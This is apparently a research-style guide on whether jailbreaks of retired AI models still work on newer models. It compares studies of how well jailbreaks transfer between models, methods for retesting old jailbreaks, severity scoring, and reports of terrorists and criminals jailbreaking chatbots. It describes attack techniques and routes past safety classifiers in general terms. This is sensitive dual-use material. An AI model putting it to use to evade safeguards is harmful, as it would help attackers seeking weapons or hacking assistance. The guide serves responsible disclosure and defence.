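| Harmful request disguised as an ordinary task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| Conversation over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| Translation into other languages | 19.2% | 0.95 |
| Automatic variations on a stock prompt | 7.8% | 0.31 |
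| Cipher | 3.7% | 0.14 |

A technique based on automated search had the highest transfer rate, so computer-optimised jailbreaks can spread beyond their source model. Persuasion reached fewer targets but kept 90% of its success rate, compared with 46% for the search technique. Disguising the request as an ordinary task kept only 43%, although it is also a plain-language technique. The cipher did worst on both measures, perhaps because it works only if the target model can decode the message.

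A high transfer ratio can be misleading when the success rate on the source model is low. A technique that works on 2% of requests to the source model and 6% of requests to the target has a ratio of 3, but it still fails 94% of the time on the target. The technique with the highest ratio in the full comparison, 2.62, worked in only 11.4% of attempts on the target models.

The evidence supports a modest preference for caution with plain-language jailbreaks. Which details are sensitive also depends on the type of jailbreak. Knowing that an attack uses a suffix helps an attacker very little without the string itself or the search code. For a persuasion technique, a clear account of the mechanism (level 5) may be enough for a reader to write a version for a current model.

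### Why the 2026 figures differ so much

Two other papers include commercial models, and their results differ widely. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried them on models from other companies. *ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed conversations that had worked on one model to see if they worked on others.

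| Study | Source | Target | Reported transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | Four models | Three open-weight models | 43.4% (best technique) |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.6% |
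| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | 67.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 92.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | 95.9% |

The results differ partly because the studies counted different jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues replayed only those that had worked on the source model, which matches the definition of transfer rate used here. Xu and colleagues also counted those that had failed on it. In the invented example, that choice alone lowered the rate from 20% to 7.5%.

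Lin and colleagues also used a low threshold for success. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with the same system as Angell and colleagues, but counted scores of 0.25 or higher as successes, while Angell and colleagues required 0.5. An answer that scores 0.3, perhaps because it is vague or incomplete, is a success only under the lower threshold. The 95.9% may therefore overstate how often jailbreaks produce detailed help with weapons. The lower threshold is more reasonable for harassment or disinformation, where a mediocre answer may be good enough.

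The jailbreaks themselves also differ. *ICON* uses plain-language conversations over several turns and attributes their transfer to a tendency, shared by many models, to trust material that looks authoritative. *JailBound* tuned its jailbreaks on a single source model, which may have tied them more closely to that model.

Finally, some targets are better protected. The three lowest figures in the table are for closed commercial models, which may have filters that an open-weight model lacks. Wu and colleagues list filtering, model size and safety training as possible explanations but did not test them separately. The studies have no pair of source and target in common, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much each factor contributes.

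Wu and colleagues also report a result that seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts how well it transfers. Wu and colleagues developed two sets of jailbreaks, and the set that was generally stronger on the models it was tuned for transferred less well to every target. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 16.1% of the time, against 25.5% for the other set. (The table above gives the average of the two.)

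The most likely explanation is that the two studies mean different things by a strong jailbreak. Angell and colleagues used a fixed collection of prompts that nobody had tuned to their 20 models, so a prompt that does well on one of them probably exploits something general. Wu and colleagues tuned their prompts to the source model, so part of the strength may come from that model's quirks. Zou and colleagues saw the same effect in 2023: as their suffixes fitted the source models more closely, they eventually became less successful on other models. A finder should therefore treat a jailbreak's strength as a warning of transfer mainly when the jailbreak came from general ideas, and less so when it came from a long search on one model.

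A model's vendor is a poor predictor of whether a jailbreak will transfer to it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the most vulnerable target was Qwen3.5-9B, a later model from the same developer as the source model. But the attacks succeeded only 41.9% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the source's own generation, compared with 56.3% against Yi-6B, a model from a different company. A finder who checks only the original developer's models could easily miss some of the models most at risk.

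### From an older model to a newer one

These studies mostly test models from the same period, while a jailbreak of a retired model has to transfer from an older model to a newer one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested models from that year. Angell and colleagues compared 20 models from a few neighbouring generations, but they averaged the results for each pair in both directions, which hides the difference between old-to-new and new-to-old transfer. Xu and colleagues likewise report one average for each technique across all their source and target models.

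Jailbreaks may transfer much more easily in one direction than the other. The highest figure in the table, 95.9%, is for jailbreaks that went from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A retired model's jailbreaks would have to transfer from an older model to a newer one. If jailbreaks transfer more easily from strict models to lax ones, and developers have made their newer models stricter, old jailbreaks should work less well than these averages suggest.

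The closest match to the retirement case is the *JailBound* test, in which the source model dates from 2024 and the commercial targets from 2025. The success rates of 21% to 36% on those targets show that an older model can still be useful for developing attacks on newer ones. But the jailbreaks were new in 2026, so the targets' developers could not have trained against them. Developers may have been able to train against a jailbreak that has been public for years or that its finder reported.

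A jailbreak that its finder never reported may transfer better than a well-known one, because no developer has had a reason to block it. If the finder publishes it when the affected model is retired, other companies will have had no earlier warning. The finder therefore has a stronger reason to tell those companies privately first than someone whose jailbreak is already well known.

Newer models are not always stricter, and those now on the market vary widely in quality. If a careful developer retires a well-guarded model, a jailbreak that worked on it may fail on the equally well-guarded successor but succeed on a cheap model that another company released last month. Xu and colleagues warn of this risk for weaker models in general. Attackers may already have easier ways into such a model, which would make the old jailbreak less valuable to them, but the finder should check before assuming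 so.

Even a low average transfer rate can leave a substantial risk when there are many target models. Suppose a jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each of five current models. If the results were independent, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of working on at least one. With 20 models, the chance would be almost 99%. Similar models tend to fail together, so the true chances are probably lower, but they cannot be below 20%.

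None of the models tested in these studies is as recent as Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5.5, so the published rates cannot show how today's best-guarded models would respond. The rates are most useful for deciding which models to test first. A finder should start with the successor, models that may have been trained on the retired model's answers, and less guarded models from other vendors, and should try the jailbreak several times on each, with some rewording.

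## Testing whether an old jailbreak still works on newer versions

A few groups have run the same jailbreaks, or the same kinds of attack, on successive versions of a model. These tests resemble the case of a retired model more closely than most transfer studies do. Their results suggest that exact old prompts often fail on well-guarded successors, but that the ideas behind them keep working for longer. A new version is also sometimes easier to break than the one before it.

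### One catalogue, three Claude models

0DIN, a company that collects reports of AI flaws, runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many worked on three Claude models.

| Claude model | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks that worked | 130 | 91 | at least 11 |

0DIN had to stop the last test early because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Hall expected the count to rise once testing could resume.

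These counts can't be turned into survival rates because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue. 0DIN's public page listed 859 reports, but outsiders can't tell whether the test used all of them. Hall also doesn't say whether the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 were among the 91 that worked on Opus 4.8. The severity of the jailbreaks is unknown too, and eleven that produce insults would matter far less than one that produces help with a weapon. The post omits how many times 0DIN tried each jailbreak and how it judged success.

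0DIN also sells a scanner that runs tests of this kind, so it benefits when customers think new models are vulnerable. Falling counts would not help it sell the scanner, which makes the trend a little more believable, though it is still only one company's trend across one developer's models. The count of 11 may be more useful to a finder, because those jailbreaks worked on the new model within hours of its release without being adapted.

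### A newer version can be weaker

Hall describes Anthropic as making its models harder to jailbreak with every release. A later study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found an exception. Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful.

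| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, guided by the target's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Average of the two | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a finder who saw a persuasion technique fail on Fable 5 would have been unwise to assume that it would fail on Fable 5.1.

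The last row of the table is the closest to a test of old jailbreaks. Its fixed templates included ciphers, other encodings and stock role-play, all of which have circulated for years. They succeeded 97 times in almost 94,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The attacks that still worked were mostly new ones the attacking model wrote for each request, and they usually succeeded within one or two rounds of rewriting.

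### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tested old jailbreak techniques on different companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. The building blocks of some successful jailbreaks take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

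Of the 67 techniques, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional setting. Another 21 strengthen a core strategy, for example by giving the model a persona. The rest are 17 ways to transform the text, such as encoding it, and 6 follow-up messages sent after the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand.

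The team then wrote 360 attacker goals, meaning harmful requests to the model, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that did not state harmful intent, and the other half were plainly harmful.

Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the team eliminated combinations over three rounds. To advance against a given model in a given domain, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 goals, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. In the third round, it counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the domain's 72 goals. This definition is demanding, so a jailbreak that worked on half the goals would not appear in the results.

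In July 2026 the team applied this procedure to the flagship models of four companies.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

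The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. For Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert ones.

The results also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it found some in every other domain on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A finder should therefore retest a jailbreak in the domain where it originally worked, since its failure in biology is little evidence that it would fail for cyberattacks.

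Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models. Like their successors, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks. Among the expert combinations, Grok 4.3 had ten for biology, and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

0DIN found 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 and FAR.AI found none, probably because they counted different things. 0DIN counted any catalogue jailbreak that worked, whatever its severity. FAR.AI counted only those that worked on most requests in one of the most heavily guarded domains. A finder should ask which kind of success matters for their jailbreak.

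### What the spread says about old public techniques

The same public ideas produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two flagship models and none on the other two, so an attacker who fails on one model can try another. The results also show that a technique's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. The target's defences matter more, and Timm and colleagues credit the two resistant models' results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

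However, the team took the idea from a published prompt and wrote a new, general version of it instead of testing old prompts word for word. They expected exact copies to do worse because "providers patch widely-circulated exact attacks", while the underlying mechanism could still work in a new form. The leaderboard is therefore much stronger evidence about mechanisms (level 5) than about old working prompts (level 6). Franco's near-zero result for fixed templates is consistent with exact copies doing worse, at least for Claude models.

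Once a developer has trained against a well-known jailbreak prompt, a reader may get more use out of the explanation of how it worked than out of the prompt itself. People tend to worry about the prompt and treat the explanation as safe. If nobody has reported the jailbreak, the prompt remains dangerous too.

The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also cover only some kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack in response to the target's answers, because these cost far more to run. Such methods often do better against strong models. One of them, Franco's search attack, succeeded on 5% of requests to Fable 5.

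### Known attacks on open-weight models

Open-weight models often run without the separate safeguards that protected Fable 5. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a study for MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They gave each model 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, first unaltered and then with known jailbreak techniques applied. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

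The models varied widely around that average. For the three smaller ones, the share rose by about 21 percentage points. Three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, and either explanation fits the study's results. If a model can't decode a cipher, for example, the jailbreak fails for a reason unrelated to safety, and a more capable successor might decode the request and comply.

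Success also varied by type of attack. Role-play and templates led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording each succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Stock role-play worked well on these models but very badly on the Claude models that Franco tested, though the two studies used different prompts and judges.

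Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. Some of the attacks were several years old, and newer models may resist them better. The original papers also used different definitions of success. A finder should not assume a jailbreak's published success rate still holds, even for the technique's best-known version.

The absolute figures are uncertain because the automated judge made many mistakes. Compared with human ratings, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't have applied to the whole benchmark, or the judge would have flagged at least that share of all answers instead of 18.65%. The human-rated answers were probably harder to judge than most. The rise under attack is more informative than either absolute figure alone, but jailbreaks may change how often the judge is wrong.

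### How jailbreaks came and went in 2023

New jailbreaks were already replacing old ones in 2023. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, mostly from a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. They used archived vote counts to estimate which prompts people would have chosen each day, assuming that half of users picked the most popular prompts and half picked those gaining votes.

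The favourite prompts changed repeatedly over the ten months, as one after another took over a large share of the daily sample. The estimates are based on votes rather than records of attacks, so they show what people recommended better than what they used. The data cover only human-written jailbreaks sent in a single message.

Piet and colleagues then trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained it every week on its own past judgments, it kept up almost perfectly, which would not have happened if the new jailbreaks had been completely different from the old ones. They concluded that universal jailbreaks evolved gradually, so a prompt that has dropped out of use may have close descendants that still work.

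### Which models to test, and with whose permission

A finder needs permission before retesting a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues point out that the terms of commercial services may forbid adversarial testing. The simplest way to get permission is through a bug bounty programme that covers the model, but the developer can also give written consent. Permission also makes the result more reliable. On an ordinary account, the developer may block the user after the first few attempts, and every later failure would then be caused by the block.

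Each test also reveals the jailbreak to whoever runs the model, and they may store the prompts. This is harmless if the finder already plans to report the jailbreak to that company. It matters more with small hosting companies that the finder knows little about. The finder can avoid this problem by testing an open-weight model on their own computer.

The list of models should include:

- the retired model's direct successor;
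- any older versions that customers can still get, since Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to a technique that newer Claude models resisted;
- at least one strong and one weakly guarded model from other companies;
- at least one open-weight model.

For each test, the finder should write down the exact version, the date and the settings, including how much the model reasons before it answers. The date matters because a developer can replace a classifier without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Timm and colleagues mostly tested models at high levels of reasoning, which generally make them harder to jailbreak. An attacker can pick the lowest level, so the finder should test that too.

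The finder should also choose test requests carefully, because a successful test produces a harmful answer. For most kinds of harm, the finder can use less dangerous requests from the same category. This doesn't work well for biological weapons, where a classifier may let mild requests through and block only serious ones. The developer or a government institute should run those tests.

Two controls help show what the jailbreak contributes. The finder should send the same requests without the jailbreak, because some models answer them anyway. When Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests. The finder should also run the jailbreak on the original model before it retires, using the same software and settings. If the jailbreak no longer works there, the test setup may be at fault, or the developer may have already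 blocked it.

### How many tries it takes

One try per request is too few to tell whether an old jailbreak still works. Angell and colleagues tried each of their jailbreak prompts ten times and found that most got the same score every time, but nearly one in five failed completely on one try and succeeded completely on another.

A single confirmed success is enough to treat the jailbreak as live, so the finder can stop there. A run of failures is harder to interpret. Suppose the jailbreak has a chance *p* of working on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

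(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if 300 tries all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Tries, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
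| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These figures are upper limits, so the true rate after 300 failures may well be zero. Ten failures rule out very little, though many people would regard them as a thorough check. The finder would need about 5,800 failures in a row to bring the last column down to 5%, which is practical with automated testing but not by hand.

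The number of tries worth running depends on the harm. For a jailbreak that produces insults, 30 tries on each model may be enough, because an attacker gains little from an occasional success. For one that helps with a cyberattack, even one success in 100 tries could do damage, so 300 tries is a sensible minimum.

The tries also have to be independent, and repeated tries of the same request are not. Suppose a finder tests Alder's old jailbreak on Alder 2 with 30 different requests, ten times each, and all 300 tries fail. This is good evidence about those 30 requests. For untested requests, it is better to use a sample size of 30, which means the jailbreak might still work on up to 9.5% of them. Adding new requests is therefore usually better than repeating old ones, as long as each request gets several tries.

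### Judging the answers

The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of model does. Franco's five AI judges rated the same 6,840 answers, all of which an earlier automated check had marked as successes. The strictest judge rated 20% of them harmful, and the most lenient rated 66.5% harmful.

A judge that misses real successes also weakens the statistics above. FAR.AI's combination of three automated checks missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified, including a third of those in biology. If the finder's judge also misses 23.6% of successes, 300 apparent failures provide only as much evidence as about 229 confirmed ones. The highest plausible success rate then rises from 1% to 1.3%, and at that rate an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries rises from 63% to about 73%.

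False alarms are easier to correct. FAR.AI's checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, which would produce about seven false alarms in 300 tries, few enough for a person to read them all. The finder should also read a random sample of the attempts that appear to have failed, especially those with long answers, because an answer may open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content.

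The judge should check whether the response gives specific, usable help with the original request, not just whether the model refused. For technical subjects, the finder may need an expert to check the content's accuracy. FAR.AI's checks did not test accuracy, so some of its universal jailbreaks may have produced confident but wrong answers.

The finder should record what blocked each failed attempt. If a classifier blocks the request before the model answers, the test doesn't show whether the jailbreak still works on the model itself. The same model may be available elsewhere without that classifier, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

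### Trying adapted versions

The finder should run the exact prompt first, then reworded versions, since attackers can reword a published prompt. The finder should then combine the same idea with one or two well-known techniques, because FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks were combinations.

Setting a limit in advance helps, such as two hours or 50 rewrites of the jailbreak for each model. Without one, finders may stop too early because they want to publish, or keep going indefinitely because they are worried. An AI model can do the rewriting, as in Franco's tests, where the attacks needed no human expert. A privately run model is better for this because it doesn't reveal the jailbreak to another company.

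The rule of three does not apply to adapted versions of a jailbreak as a group, because it assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Each version has its own chance, and a skilled attacker does not choose versions at random. FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 46% of attempts, against about 2% for random combinations of the same techniques. So fifty failed versions are partly evidence about the person who wrote them. A second tester who has not seen the first one's attempts would probably add more evidence than another fifty versions from the same person.

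If an adapted version works, the finder has a live flaw to report, even if the original prompt fails everywhere.

### What a failed retest leaves open

A thorough retest can show that a particular prompt rarely works on the models tested, with the requests and settings used. But the idea behind the prompt may still work in a form that no tester thought of, or later, when someone combines it with a technique that does not exist yet.

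A jailbreak that fails on one version may work on the next, either because the newer model is weaker against that kind of attack, as Fable 5.1 appears to have been against persuasion, or because it is capable enough to follow instructions that confused its predecessor. A finder who retests in March and publishes in September should therefore test again just before publication and include any models released in between.

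If the exact prompt has failed hundreds of times on every current model tested, its text is probably of little direct use to an attacker. These failures support publishing the prompt more than they support publishing a full explanation of why it once worked, because a reader would need that explanation to build the next version.

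## What attackers gain from disclosure

Even if an old jailbreak still works on a current model, publishing it does harm only if it gives attackers something they couldn't already get as easily. Some of what they want is available without a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog with United Nations support, sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), 32% of the requests produced usable information, rising to 42% when the watchdog presented the same questions as research. The harm from presenting them as research is therefore only the increase of ten percentage points.

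### The draft severity scale

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which Anthropic published in July 2026, applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. Two of its four axes describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how quickly it could become a real problem. The table combines Anthropic's definitions with the examples in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

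| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

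Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few that work.

The total of the four scores gives the level, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it, for example because developers can't fix the jailbreak soon or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known flaws. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates level 4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, rates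 level 0.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. The hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak would therefore rate level 0 today, even though the jailbroken model does the same thing as before.

### Rating a retired model's jailbreak

Once nobody can use a model, a jailbreak of it gives attackers no capability gain and rates level 0 for that model. The finder has to rate the technique again for each live model it works on.

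Suppose a jailbreak of Alder, one of the invented models from earlier, helps attackers write code that exploits software flaws and also works on Birch. Alder's developer retires the model, but Birch remains on sale.

| Axis | Alder, retired | Birch, jailbreak confidential | Birch, jailbreak published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High | High |
| Breadth | Not scored | Medium | Medium |
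| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Medium | Medium |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Zero | Full score |
| Result | Level 0 | Lower total | Higher total |

Publication changes only one axis, but it moves Birch from the bottom of that axis to the top. It adds the same number of points to a minor jailbreak as to a serious one. But harm rises so steeply between levels that going from level 3 to level 4 adds far more harm than going from level 1 to level 2.

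The effect also depends on how much detail is disclosed. A working prompt gets the full discoverability score, but a notice that names only the class of technique should get a lower one, unless any reader could turn it into a working prompt in a few minutes.

If Birch is more capable than Alder, the same technique unlocks more, and a capability gain rating from Alder's time will be too low. The rating could also be too high, because the other tools available to attackers have improved. Resilient Cyber notes, for example, that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the results of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension.

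### What the scale leaves out

Because breadth counts tasks rather than models, a jailbreak that works only on Birch can get the same score as one that works on ten companies' models. The scoring system in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by contrast, includes a "blast radius", which is the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed grading jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. "Scope" could mean the range of tasks or the range of models, so a finder should check the definition before relying on a rating. With Anthropic's draft, the finder can rate each live model separately, then report the highest level and the number of models affected.

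Resilient Cyber criticises the draft for ignoring where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak does much less damage in a customer service chatbot than in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter's author helped found a competing scoring project, but the criticism is sound. These differences also make public disclosure harder to assess, because whoever finds a jailbreak can't know every product that runs on the affected model.

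Severity is also different from likelihood. Software security has a separate score, EPSS, that estimates the chance of attackers exploiting a particular flaw within 30 days. In Anthropic's draft, a level 4 rating means that a jailbreak could do great damage if somebody used it, but the draft has no score for how likely that is.

### How much capability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak gives an attacker little if it leaves the model unable to give useful answers. In earlier tests, some jailbreaks sharply lowered Claude's score on PhD-level science, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the loss is much smaller in more capable models.

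The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an unmodified Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

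Stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. A cipher jailbreak that produced nonsense on a weak retired model might therefore produce good answers on a stronger successor, if it got past the successor's safeguards. Plain-language jailbreaks reduced answer quality only slightly on models more capable than Haiku 4.5.

Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on those that need only recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of agentic work, where the model carries out a task over many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost about 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore be much better at answering questions than at running a long operation.

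The team also measured whether the jailbreaks got past Anthropic's biological classifier, using 25 harmful requests on three models.

| Kind of jailbreak | Requests the classifier did not block | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The next-best jailbreak | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
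| Most of the others | Near zero | Varied widely |

Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, so an attacker would not have gained much from how little they reduced the model's capability. The exceptions matter more for disclosure, because if an old jailbreak still gets past a current classifier, the finder should assume that the model behind it will give competent answers.

The study covers only Claude models, and choosing the right answer to a science question is easier than planning an attack. Zhu and colleagues still recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make models less capable. Their conclusion is more credible because it is inconvenient for their employer.

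### Boko Haram's jailbreak training

The most detailed evidence of misuse by an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in 57 face-to-face sessions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees said both main factions had used AI to help design explosives, troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. The tools they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

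*Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former members of one faction, foreign operatives visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak models. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops with encryption software and tools for hiding a user's location. When a model refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

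Interviewees credited AI with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks. However, Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Some requests were for general information that a model might have given without a jailbreak. Following the AI's advice could also get fighters killed. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes a faction that used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

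The study did not test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards, but it shows that an organised group can learn jailbreaking from personal tutors, who can adapt a technique when it stops working. Such a group needs published prompts less than a lone amateur does. But amateurs can share prompts too. According to DW, two researchers from Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, reported in a June 2026 analysis that they had seen extremists share prompts and links to chatbot conversations.

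### Criminals who jailbreak models

A Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used a jailbroken version of Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers, in more than 200 sessions in March and April 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), which draws on research by the security company TrendAI, reports that he controlled eight computers at a dental clinic and got into its patient database. He claimed to be an authorised security tester. Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026) reports that he had run a fraud campaign against American conspiracy believers largely by hand from 2021 to 2025, before a jailbroken Gemini model expanded what he could do.

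Zhu and colleagues measured a 40% loss in agentic work, but in his case, even if the jailbreak made Gemini less capable, the model was still good enough to help one person break into a small business.

Other criminals misuse commercial models too. Cisco's Talos group studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online and found that hackers of all skill levels were getting help, mostly from closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers bypassed safeguards easily. People without the skill to do this can buy access to jailbroken models on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Google found that one such service, Xanthorox, claimed to run on its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

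None of these accounts traces an attack to a jailbreak that a researcher had published. The closest case involves another Russian-speaking criminal, "Trim". *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (Cyber Security News) reports that on 13 March 2026 he used a cybercrime forum to post methods that he claimed would bypass Claude Opus's safeguards. He also turned jailbroken models into an automated tool for probing computer systems. This shows that criminals publish jailbreaks for one another, but Trim wrote the post himself, and it is unclear whether anyone else used his methods successfully.

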